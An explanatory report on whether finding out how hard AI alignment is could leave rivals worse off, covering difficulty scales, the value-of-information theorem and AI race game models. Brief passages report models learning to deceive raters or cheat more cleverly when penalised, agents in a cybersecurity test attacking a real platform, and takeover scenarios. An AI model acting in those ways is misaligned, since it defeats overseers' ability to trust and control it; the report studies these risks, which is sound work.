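# Harmful consequences of finding out how hard AI alignment is

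## What would it mean to find out how hard alignment is, and why is that usually thought good?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Alignment difficulty is how much time, effort and new insight that work will take. Researchers disagree widely about how hard it will be to align systems far more capable than today's. Some expect current training methods, applied with care, to be enough. Others think nobody will manage it in the time available, and a few think it is impossible. The difficulty affects how fast companies can safely build AI, whether governments should stop them, and what researchers should work on, so most people who work on AI risk assume that finding out would help. A theorem supports this assumption, but it covers only one decision-maker acting alone, and much of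 the harm that finding out could do arises in other situations.

### Scales of difficulty

*Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) sets out a detailed scale, expanding a thread by Chris Olah of Anthropic. The scale grades difficulty by the least demanding technique that would be enough to align "transformative" AI, roughly AI powerful enough to change the world's course.

| Level | What would be enough |
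|---|---|
| 1 | Almost nothing: models trained without plainly bad goals follow the common-sense meaning of their instructions |
| 2 | Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): people rate a model's answers, and the ratings steer its training |
| 3 | Constitutional AI: feedback generated by AI supplements the human ratings and covers edge cases |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: people use AI help to supervise work they could not judge unaided |
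| 5 | Scalable oversight, improved by research that already-aligned AI systems carry out |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses advanced interpretability tools, which look for signs of deception inside the model |
| 7 | Experiments on dangerous but still containable systems, to learn how misalignment arises |
| 8 | Theory worked out in advance, because experiments would be unsafe or come too late |
| 9 | A new kind of AI in place of deep learning |
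| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible in principle |

Up to level 3, good behaviour in testing is a fair guide to how a system will behave later. From level 4 on, the working assumption is that a system that understands its own situation and gets perfect marks from human raters has probably learned to show them what they want to see. From level 8 on, systems gain capability so suddenly that earlier alignment methods stop working, which the researcher Nate Soares calls a sharp left turn. The scale ranks the levels without measuring the gaps between them, though *Ten Levels* puts the biggest jumps between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8.

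The required level may also rise as models improve. In 2023 *Ten Levels* placed both GPT-4 and the methods in use between levels 2 and 3, and said the next model might need level 5. People who agree on all this can still disagree about how capable an aligned AI has to be before it makes the world safer. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks no known method works at every level of capability, but that none needs to, because aligning a system that can take over alignment research would be enough. Someone who wants a method that works at every level of capability will consider the same problem much harder.

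A forum writer proposed a coarser measure in the same period, the alignment tax. It is a ratio:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{years to build aligned AGI if nobody builds AGI until more than 95\% confident it is safe}}{\text{years to build AGI in the world as it is}}$$

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A tax of 1 means that caution adds no time. On the writer's 2023 reading, machine-learning researchers who dismissed the problem implied a tax of about 1, and the leading laboratories about 1.1 to 1.5. Many at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism, gave real weight to a tax of 2 or more, with some weight on much higher values. If AGI were ten years off, these taxes would mean no delay, one to five extra years, and ten or more extra years, respectively. The ratio is more useful than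 the ten levels for deciding how long to wait, but less useful for choosing a research project.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse and social upheaval. Anthropic expected that its alignment work would then mostly speed up useful applications, and said it might turn to helping policymakers. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific effort can avert it, and Anthropic's job would be to identify the risks and to find and spread safe ways of training. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people. Anthropic would then gather as much evidence as it could that safety techniques fail, and raise the alarm so that institutions could prevent the development of dangerous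 AI. It also mentioned halting progress in a "near-pessimistic" world while safety research caught up. It said everyone should act as though the worst case might be true until there was enough evidence to rule it out. Each plan makes sense only in its own scenario, so Anthropic's strategy depends on finding out which one is real.

Nobody has yet settled how hard alignment is. Early in 2026 some researchers were becoming less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left an AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, and that David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%. Leike replied in the same article that the field was still working "on easy mode", because no model was really superhuman. By the autumn, after AI agents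 under test had broken into real companies' systems, the pessimists were more prominent. In October the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell said that alignment with human goals might be impossible, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. In November Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence, according to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026). Some people on both sides have not moved. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI expects superintelligence built with current methods to go "catastrophically wrong", while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls the risk of a takeover overblown.

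Many of the percentages in this dispute are closer to estimates of losing control than of alignment difficulty. This report uses *p* for the probability that the first very powerful AI escapes its makers' control. Harder alignment raises *p*, but so do haste and neglect, so two people who agree about the technical problem can differ tenfold on *p*. Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if the industry built as fast as it could, but that he expects the real risk to be much lower because it won't build that fast, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports. He also called any such figure a subjective opinion. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, thinks the risk depends heavily on how much people try, and that strong international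 coordination and investment could bring it down to 7%.

### What finding out could consist of

Resolving uncertainty about how hard alignment is means getting evidence strong enough to change someone's beliefs about it. Several kinds of evidence could do this, some more conclusively than others.

A researcher might show a failure in a small model. In work on "model organisms", named after laboratory species such as fruit flies, researchers build toy settings in which they try to bring out deception or cheating in a real model, then test whether the standard remedies remove it. If misbehaviour appears easily and survives the remedies, the lower levels of the scale become less likely. But because the researchers provoked the failure, the experiment gives only limited evidence of how often it would arise unprovoked in a much larger system.

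Or a method might keep working as models grow. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, even though researchers had put less effort into it than he had hoped. Garriga-Alonso generalises from results like that, arguing that progress has been smooth and no single new model gains a decisive advantage, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, as engineers do with bridges. A common reply is that a misaligned model need not seize power itself, because developers will use it to help design its successor and it could shape that successor to its own ends. There is also contrary evidence about present methods. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises Christiano's case, which includes the finding that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers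 penalise cheating.

A mathematical proof would come closest to settling how hard alignment is, though only where its assumptions hold. Mathematicians might prove that a certain kind of training can rule out deception, or that it cannot. The forum writer who defined the alignment tax guessed that strong negative theoretical results would be easier to get if alignment is extremely hard.

Finally, incidents provide vivid evidence about how hard alignment is, but they are hard to interpret. In 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. 80,000 Hours reports Christiano's view that the episode followed almost the same arc as an attempted takeover would, and that the agents mainly lacked the ambition to take over fully and the view of humans as obstacles. *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, an essay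 in Social Europe, attributes the episode to training models on crude measures of success, and finds no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models will escape control. The incident is evidence of a hard problem if Christiano is right, but of careless work on a problem that may be easier if the essay is right.

We will therefore probably learn only part of the answer. A more specific reason to expect this is that a method that falls short will, if it works at all, make a system look aligned for a while, as *Ten Levels* points out. Anthropic similarly said that the worst scenario might look like the best until very powerful systems exist. It expected some of its own methods to produce models that appear aligned even under very hard tests, and acknowledged that this result would fit either a very optimistic scenario or one of the most pessimistic. It thought that telling the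 two apart would be nearly impossible without interpretability, and "merely very difficult" with it. So a clear failure of RLHF that persists after careful attempts to fix it is strong evidence against level 2, but the absence of such failures is only weak evidence against level 8.

It also matters who has the evidence. Knowledge is private when only one actor has it, such as a company that has seen its own model fail an internal test. It is public when everyone has it. It is common knowledge when, in addition, everyone knows that the others have it, knows that the others know this, and so on. Infobae reports that Christiano gave an example of private knowledge in Toronto, on the related question of how fast AI research is accelerating. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks at Anthropic going through private data and reached a conclusion similar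 to his, but could not publish their results. Common knowledge requires more than publication. Suppose two rival laboratories each read the same alarming paper, but neither is sure that the other has read or believed it. The finding is public, but each may still expect the other to carry on as before. A joint statement, or a demonstration that both watch together, would remove that doubt.

### The case for learning

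The forum writer gives the fullest argument for why finding out how hard alignment is should help, but rated it only 60% likely to be largely correct. The argument starts from how widely estimates of the alignment tax vary. Little direct evidence supports any of them, and part of the uncertainty is "Knightian", meaning that nobody has a sound basis for putting probabilities on the possibilities. Its main claim is that finding out that alignment is hard may be much easier than achieving it, because the causes that would make it hard, such as deception or a failure of trained behaviour to carry over to new situations, may show up in small systems well below human ability. Researchers could write down what the rival views predict about such systems and test those predictions.

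Knowing how hard alignment is would help people decide what to do about AGI. If alignment were easy, and everyone knew that the chance of success exceeded 95%, there would be a strong case for carrying on, given the other dangers humanity faces over a century. If it were known to be out of reach for fifty years, stopping AGI by international agreement would be the only option left, and measures too drastic to risk under uncertainty would become reasonable. Such an agreement would need evidence that laboratories and governments could all see and accept. The writer therefore concludes that if alignment is hard and time is short, the first job is to discover that alignment is hard and convince everyone else. *Ten Levels* supports the same conclusion on strategic grounds, because some policies that are necessary for success if alignment is easy are dangerous if it is hard, and a confident answer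 would make it far simpler to choose among them.

One commenter described a method that seemed implicit in Anthropic's approach, in which researchers solve the easy problems, move on to harder ones, and judge how hard alignment is from their rate of progress. The commenter thought this would be fine only if researchers were not fooling themselves about what they had solved, and if no single missing piece could block further progress. Otherwise, steady progress on easy problems would be weak evidence about the hard ones, which is a reason to look for evidence of the hard ones directly.

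### The theorem

The general claim is that free information cannot hurt a rational decision-maker in expectation. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, dates Ramsey's note to the 1920s.

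Suppose someone must choose an act *a* without knowing which state of the world *h* is the true one, and *U(a,h)* is how good the result would be. Choosing now has the expected value

$$\max_a \sum_h \Pr(h)\,U(a,h).$$

Suppose the person can first observe an experiment with possible results *e*, and then choose the best act in the light of the result. By Bayes's theorem the expected value of doing so is

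$$\sum_e \Pr(e)\max_a \sum_h \Pr(h\mid e)\,U(a,h)=\sum_e \max_a \sum_h \Pr(e\mid h)\Pr(h)\,U(a,h).$$

One of the results must occur, so the first expression equals $\max_a \sum_e \sum_h \Pr(e\mid h)\Pr(h)\,U(a,h)$. The two expressions now differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum over results. Choosing the best act separately for each result gives at least as high a total as choosing a single act for all of them, and a higher total if some result would change the choice. In *Don’t Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government that wants to maximize its citizens' total net income does at least as well by picking the best tax regime for each state as by imposing one regime on all fifty.

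The difference between the two expected values is the value of information. Good's version assumes that one learns some fact for certain, which evidence about alignment will rarely allow, but Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the result to evidence that only shifts one's degrees of belief. David Blackwell's theorem of the early 1950s adds a way to rank sources of evidence. As *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains, one source is more informative than another if every Bayesian decision-maker would do at least as well with it, whatever the decision, and adding noise to a source always makes it less informative. The ranking leaves some sources unranked against each other. For example, one test for misalignment might be better for deciding whether to release a model, and another for deciding whether to train a bigger one.

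A small example illustrates the theorem. A single planner, with no rivals, can build a very powerful AI or wait. Building is worth 10 if people keep control and −90 if they lose it, and waiting is worth 0. If the chance of losing control is *p*, building is worth $10(1-p)-90p = 10-100p$, so it is better than waiting only when *p* is below 10%. The planner thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy, with *p* at 2%, or hard, with *p* at 38%.

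| | Easy (*p* = 2%) | Hard (*p* = 38%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 8 | −28 | −10 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn first, then choose | 8 (build) | 0 (wait) | 4 |

Without information, the planner waits and gets 0. With it, the planner builds in the easy case and waits in the hard case, for an expected payoff of 4. The information is therefore worth 4, and the planner should be willing to give up any amount up to that to get it.

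All of the gain here comes from good news, because the planner would have waited without it. If the odds that alignment is easy were 90%, the planner would build without finding out, for an expected payoff of 4.4. Finding out first would raise that to 7.2, and the whole gain of 2.8 would come from avoiding a mistake after bad news. The value of an answer depends on what people would do without one, and in the real world several companies are already building.

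### What the theorem requires

The information has to be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to mean that getting it uses no money or time and forgoes no opportunities. Gathering evidence about alignment can take a lot of money and time, and can mean giving up other opportunities. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that compelling evidence of danger would require large models. If that is right, a developer must go some way towards building a dangerous system to learn whether to build it.

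The argument that finding out is good also assumes that investigating doesn't change the facts. Skyrms illustrates the point with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, told to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure. Level 7 of the ten-level scale consists of experiments on potentially catastrophic systems, and an experiment that goes wrong could cause the loss of control it was meant to study. Alignment research can also make models more useful and so speed up the development of stronger ones. *Ten Levels* counts this among the downsides of working on methods that turn out to be insufficient.

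The decision-maker also has to interpret the evidence correctly, act well on it, and be certain beforehand of doing both. Suppose the planner's test always returns "easy" when alignment is easy, but also returns it with probability *f* when alignment is hard. A planner who believes the test is perfect will build whenever it returns "easy". The actual expected result is then $4-14f$, which is negative once *f* exceeds about 29%. At *f* = 50% it is −3, worse than never having tested. A planner who knew that *f* was 50% would ignore the verdict, wait, and get 0. The theorem therefore still holds when the test is flawed, but not when the planner misjudges how reliable the test is. This requirement is the most likely to fail in practice, because a hard world may look much like an easy one at first.

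Philosophers have found subtler failures. In one of Ahmed and Salow's cases, someone who glances at an unmarked clock can place the hand only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is odd, and the reverse holds when the truth is even. Someone offered a bet on odd or even does better not to look, even if they know all this in advance, because they cannot tell exactly which evidence the glance has given them. The proof also relies on maximising expected utility. People who care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average can sometimes reasonably refuse free evidence, and many decision theories for imprecise probabilities have the same consequence. This bears directly on the forum argument, which holds that much of the uncertainty about alignment is Knightian,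 meaning that precise probabilities are missing.

These cases are fairly special, and a careful planner could avoid several of them. But developers and governments, however careful, cannot meet the requirement of a single decision-maker. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) explains that more information cannot hurt a lone decision-maker, who can always ignore it, but can hurt a player in a game with others, because the others also change what they do.

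## How can knowing more leave everyone worse off?

A company or government with rivals can ignore what it learns, just as a lone planner can, but it cannot make its rivals do the same. They may see the evidence, infer it from how the company or government behaves, or know only that it has looked. Any of these may change what the rivals do, which can harm the company or government more than the knowledge helps it, and sometimes leaves everyone worse off.

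### When others know that you know

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that information can have negative value when people act strategically. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) credits him with the point and shows how it happens in two small games. In both, an AI adviser tries to help a defender against an attacker.

In the first game, the world is in one of two equally likely states. The defender and the attacker move simultaneously. The defender guesses the state or declines to guess, and the attacker chooses L or R. The first number in each cell is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's.

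| | Attacker plays L | Attacker plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Defender guesses right | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Defender declines | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Defender guesses wrong | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

A defender who doesn't know the state will decline, because a wrong guess is so damaging. The attacker expects this and plays R, so the defender gets 3. Now suppose the adviser privately tells the defender the state. Whatever the attacker does, guessing right is better than declining, so the defender will guess. The attacker knows this and plays L, so the defender gets 2. The attacker never finds out the state and only needs to know that the defender knows it.

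The defender could get the 3 back by ignoring the adviser, but only if the attacker were sure of this and kept playing R. A promise to ignore the advice isn't believable, though, because if the attacker did play R, the defender could get 4 by using the advice. The single-planner theorem stops applying here because declining to guess no longer gives the defender the old result.

In the second game, the defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the adviser can publish proof of which. If nobody can tell, the attacker makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2 in either case. The adviser will publish proof whenever the defender is strong, because the attacker then holds off and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average falls from 2 to −3.5. In both games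 the adviser could prevent the harm by committing in advance to say nothing.

Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) studies a related problem in markets. In its example, everyone owns 100 units of corn now and will own 200 more next year if conditions are good or 80 more if they are bad. Someone who secretly learns which it will be can trade at the old prices, selling the claims that will turn out worthless and buying the ones that will pay. But if everyone learns at the same moment, prices adjust at once and they all end up with what they already had. The secret is worth a lot to one person but nothing to the community, because it only affects who gets what. Public knowledge does have social value when people can still decide what to produce, because they can direct their resources toward the conditions that are coming.

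Public information can also do harm by preventing people from insuring each other, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Suppose two farmers each own a crop worth 100, and both know that a flood will destroy one of the crops, with equal odds. If they agree beforehand to split whatever survives, each is sure of 50. If a forecast names the farm before they sign, the lucky farmer won't sign, and one ends up with 100 and the other with nothing. The average is the same, but anyone who dislikes risk would have preferred no forecast. *The Two Faces of Information*, a 2021 economics working paper, compares this loss with the benefit of letting people protect themselves against shocks. Where insurance between people is the better protection, public information can be undesirable even if it is free and accurate. An agreement between rivals to hold back on AI resembles the farmers' contract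 in that both sides may be willing to sign before they know the facts and unwilling afterwards.

### A race between two rivals

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, sets out a simple game that makes this precise. The essay responds to a common argument for building advanced AI quickly, which is that neither the United States nor China, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, should stop, because each does better by building, no matter what the other does. That would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would build even though both would prefer that neither did.

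The essay's game has two players, and each can race or pause. If both pause, each gets 0. Otherwise, the first AI built decides the outcome. With probability *p* its makers lose control of it, which is equally bad for both sides. If they keep control, the winner gains as much as the loser loses. When both race, each is equally likely to win. The table below shows one side's expected payoff when winning is worth 10, losing −10, and loss of control −90 to each side.

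| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 0 | −10 − 80*p* |
| You race | 10 − 100*p* | −90*p* |

If the rival is racing, racing is the better reply for any *p* below 1. The rival may lose control whether or not you hold back, so all you give up by pausing is your own chance of winning. If the rival is pausing, the answer depends on *p*. Racing alone is better than a shared pause only when $10-100p$ is above zero, which means when *p* is below 10%. Below that threshold the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it the game is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and to race if it does not. In general the threshold is

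$$p^*=\frac{W}{W+D},$$

where *W* is the gain from winning and *D* is the size of the loss when nobody keeps control.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose the race, or on each side's chance of winning when both race. It concerns only whether to break a shared pause, and whoever breaks it is the only one racing. The essay uses this to answer Hunter Ash, a commentator who had argued that restraint would hold only if *p* were far above 50%. That would be right if losing control were no worse than winning is good. If losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good, *p* would have to reach only 1%.

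The essay also notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement is possible by the developers' own estimates. With the payoffs used here, an estimate of 10% is exactly at the threshold, so modest evidence could turn one game into the other. If one side is more likely to win, or if losing is less bad than winning is good, the threshold doesn't change, though at very low *p* the players may prefer to race together. If a loser's AI could also escape and cause a catastrophe, high values of *p* would make pausing the only stable outcome, as the author told a reader.

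### Three cases

The essay treats *p* as a known number. Suppose instead that both sides start out unsure whether alignment is easy or hard, with equal odds, and then learn the answer together from a finding. Suppose also that they pause whenever a shared pause is stable, and otherwise race. Each side's expected payoff changes in proportion to *p*, so sides that don't know *p* act as if it equals its average. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations.

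| Case | *p* if easy / hard | Without the finding | Finding says easy | Finding says hard | Value of the finding to each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 2% / 38% | Pause: 0 | Race: −1.8 | Pause: 0 | −0.9 |
| (b) | 2% / 14% | Race: −7.2 | Race: −1.8 | Pause: 0 | +6.3 |
| (c) as (a), plus 5 to both sides from any aligned AI | 2% / 38% | Pause: 0 | Race: +3.1 | Pause: 0 | +1.55 |

Case (a) uses the same probabilities as the lone planner who could build or wait. Finding out was worth 4 to the planner, but here it is worth −0.9 to each side. Without the finding, the average *p* is 20%, well above the threshold, so the pause holds. If the two sides learn that alignment is easy, *p* falls to 2%. A side that raced alone could then expect 8, and the side it left behind could expect −11.6, so neither can safely wait and the pause collapses. When both race, their chances of winning and losing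 cancel out, leaving each side with a 2% chance of losing 90 and none of the benefit the lone planner got from building when it was safe.

In case (b) the average *p* is 8%, so both sides race while they are uncertain, at an expected loss of 7.2 each. If they learn that alignment is easy, they keep racing. If they learn that it is hard, *p* rises to 14%, racing alone is no longer worthwhile, and both pause. Finding out therefore helps only if alignment is hard, because it stops a race that should never have started.

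Case (c) keeps the probabilities from case (a) but lets an aligned AI benefit both sides, for example through new medicines or cheaper goods that spread beyond the country or company that developed it. The winner now gets 15 and the loser −5. The threshold rises to 15/105, or about 14.3%, but an average *p* of 20% is still enough to sustain the pause. If alignment turns out to be easy, both race and each expects $5\times0.98-1.8=3.1$, which is better than pausing. The finding is worth half of that. The shared gain needed to break even is $1.8/0.98$, or about 1.84, less than a fifth of the prize for winning. As in Hirshleifer's corn market, news that it is safe to race does harm when racing only decides who gets what, but can help when the race also produces something both sides want.

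So whether the finding helps or harms depends on what the two sides would have done without it. If they would have raced, public evidence can only help in this game, because good news changes nothing and bad news may stop them. If they would have paused, only good news changes what they do, and the race it starts may be better or worse than the pause.

A small change in the starting odds can determine whether a finding hurts or helps both sides. With *p* still at either 2% or 38%, as in case (a), the average *p* stays above the threshold until the odds that alignment is easy reach about 78%. Up to that point both sides pause, and a finding costs each of them at most 1.4. Just above it, both would race without the finding, which is now worth about 7.6 to each. The jump is large because, with these payoffs, accurate good news can start a race only when *p* is below 10%, which costs each side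 less than 9 in expectation, while accurate bad news stops a race only when *p* is at least 10%, which saves each side 9 or more. The harms in this game are therefore smaller than the benefits when the evidence is correct. Mistaken good news can do more harm, since a race at an actual *p* of 38% costs each side 34.2.

### Trust, and learning in private

All three cases generously assume that rivals pause whenever a shared pause is stable. Even in a stag hunt, a side should pause only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. With these payoffs, the required confidence is $(1-p)/9p$, or about 44% at an average *p* of 20%. Suppose both sides in case (a) mistrust each other and race, so each expects −18. If the question is settled publicly and alignment proves hard, *p* rises to 38% and the required confidence falls to about 18%, so they might both pause. Settling the question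 is worth 17.1 to each side if they would then pause, and nothing if they would race whatever the result.

Public evidence can therefore do the harm described in case (a) only if there is a pause to break or a realistic prospect of one. No general pause exists, so today's situation looks more like case (b) or the mistrustful version of case (a). But good news could still do harm by removing support for a pause that rivals were about to agree on.

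The outcome also depends on whether both sides learn. Suppose one rival in case (a) privately finds out how hard alignment is, and the other knows only that its rival has looked. The informed side races if alignment is easy and pauses if it is hard, which is worth 4 on average, the same as for the lone planner. The uninformed side pauses and expects −5.8. If it raced, it would expect −14.9, because it would be racing alone whenever alignment was hard. This matches Hirshleifer's market, where secret knowledge is profitable for whoever has it. Each side would therefore like to look, whatever the other does. If both look, each expects −0.9, as in the public case.

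### Does the result depend on this particular game?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, uses a slightly different model. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller but still positive amount *B*. If only one country accelerates, the other still has some chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

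Consider a country whose rival stays at the baseline pace. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from one half to $1-x$, so it gains $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ and pays *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

If *c* is larger than the left-hand side, this is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the stag hunt. The outcome is stable if both countries stay at the baseline pace, and also if both accelerate. Once one country accelerates, both incur *c*, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too.

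The condition resembles the 10% threshold, and learning *c* can help or hurt here too. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, so the dividing line is 2.4. (These illustrative numbers don't come from RAND.) If *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 9, countries that don't know it stay at the baseline pace and each gets 6. Learning that it is 1 sets off a race that leaves each with 5, so the information is worth −0.5 on average. If *c* is equally likely to be 1 or 3, they race without knowing *c* and get 4 on average, and the information is worth +1.5.

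But nothing like case (c) can occur in RAND's model, because AGI arrives whatever the countries do. Acceleration brings them no shared benefit that they would otherwise miss, and mutual acceleration always leaves each exactly *c* worse off than mutual caution. Good news can therefore never help countries that would have been cautious without it. Someone who thinks a pause would delay large benefits for everybody will find the assumption that AGI arrives regardless too pessimistic about racing, but someone who expects AGI soon under any policy will find it reasonable.

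Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks in the same way, and they leave private information and differing perceptions for later work. They argue that the countries are locked into racing if both believe the benefits of being first outweigh the risks. If both believe the risks are greater, they can cooperate, provided each can verify what the other is doing. The paper presents common knowledge of the risks as a basis for cooperation, which it would be if the risks were large. Common knowledge that the risks were small would remove that basis.

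They also study a version in which the countries choose their pace repeatedly and AGI might arrive in any round. Caution is easier to sustain when it brings large benefits in the meantime, when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, and when each country can punish the other for accelerating. This weakens case (a) somewhat, because good news need not end a pause if rivals can see what each other does and expect to keep dealing with each other for a long time. This effect weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds are left to punish acceleration.

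Katzke and Futerman (2025) think that the race to superintelligence is already a trust dilemma, their term for a stag hunt. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states rationally put survival first. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control, and damage to liberal democracy. If they are right, good news about alignment could do harm by turning a game that rivals can solve by trusting each other into a prisoner's dilemma, which they cannot solve that way. But two of the three dangers have little to do with alignment, so even very good news might not lower the total risk enough to change the game. If the race is already a prisoner's dilemma, good news about alignment would not change the game, and bad news is the only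 kind that could improve it.

### What happens when rivals learn how capable they are

The most detailed formal work on information in AI races is about uncertainty over how capable each competitor is, rather than how hard alignment is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's enmity towards its rivals, *e*, is how much it minds another team succeeding. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

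Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, all teams know everyone's. Here are the disaster risks their formulas give for two teams.

| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals, wide spread of capabilities (*e* = 1, *μ* = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
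| Milder rivals, narrow spread of capabilities (*e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in both rows, and Armstrong and colleagues find the same throughout their model. A team that doesn't know its own or its rivals' capabilities cannot tell whether cutting safety will win it the race, so it has little reason to cut it. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety when it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind. Whether public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones depends on the numbers. They are more dangerous in the first row and less dangerous in the second.

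Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, question the assumption behind these results that the team with the highest score always wins. They add luck to a race between two states through a "decisiveness" setting. At zero the race is a coin toss, and as the setting rises the stronger performer becomes more certain to win. They find that publishing capabilities has two opposing effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little chance of catching up. States that discover they are close cut safety sharply to get ahead. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In one simulation with bitter rivals, public information became more dangerous than private information at a decisiveness of about 6. In less decisive races it was safer to make capabilities public.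 Races in which states did not know even their own capabilities were always at least as safe as races in which each state knew only its own.

They illustrate the two effects with historical races.

| | Small gap behind the leader | Large gap behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: lower risk | 1950s missile race: higher risk |
| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: higher risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: lower risk |

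In the missile race, the Soviet Union bluffed about its strength without ever demonstrating it. The US Air Force believed the claims, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. If the Soviet leadership had opened its programme to inspection, there might have been far less of a race. By contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 intensified competition, because it showed the United States that a rival it had underestimated was slightly ahead. The first American satellite followed four months later. One historical case per scenario, picked to fit the theory, shows that the mechanisms are plausible but not how common they are. In a short summary of the paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including theirs.

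They expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures and progress becomes easier to predict, as happened with the atomic bomb in the early 1940s. If spending more on computing power reliably produces a better model, the AI race is becoming more decisive, and publishing information about capabilities is becoming more dangerous.

These results carry over to alignment difficulty only by analogy. Competitors learn from a finding about capabilities how large the gap between them is, and much of the effect comes from that knowledge. A finding about alignment difficulty can leave the gap unchanged while changing what everyone stands to lose. The models also assume that the effect of precautions is known and that a team at full safety always succeeds, whereas if alignment is hard, full precautions may not be enough. In practice, the two kinds of information often arrive together. A developer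 that reports how its most advanced model misbehaves also reveals something about how advanced the model is, and to that extent the results about capabilities apply directly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a case from the Manhattan Project that is the closest historical parallel to uncertainty about alignment itself. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear fusion reaction could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and privately urged a delay for more calculations. The calculations made the danger look very improbable, and the Trinity test went ahead, although he and his colleagues stayed worried until it was over. The essay on the AI race notes that if the danger had been great enough, agreeing not to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt. The reassurance was correct, but it also let the race continue. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing to help build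 the bomb if he had known Germany would fail, so information about a rival's progress, rather than about the danger, might have slowed the race.

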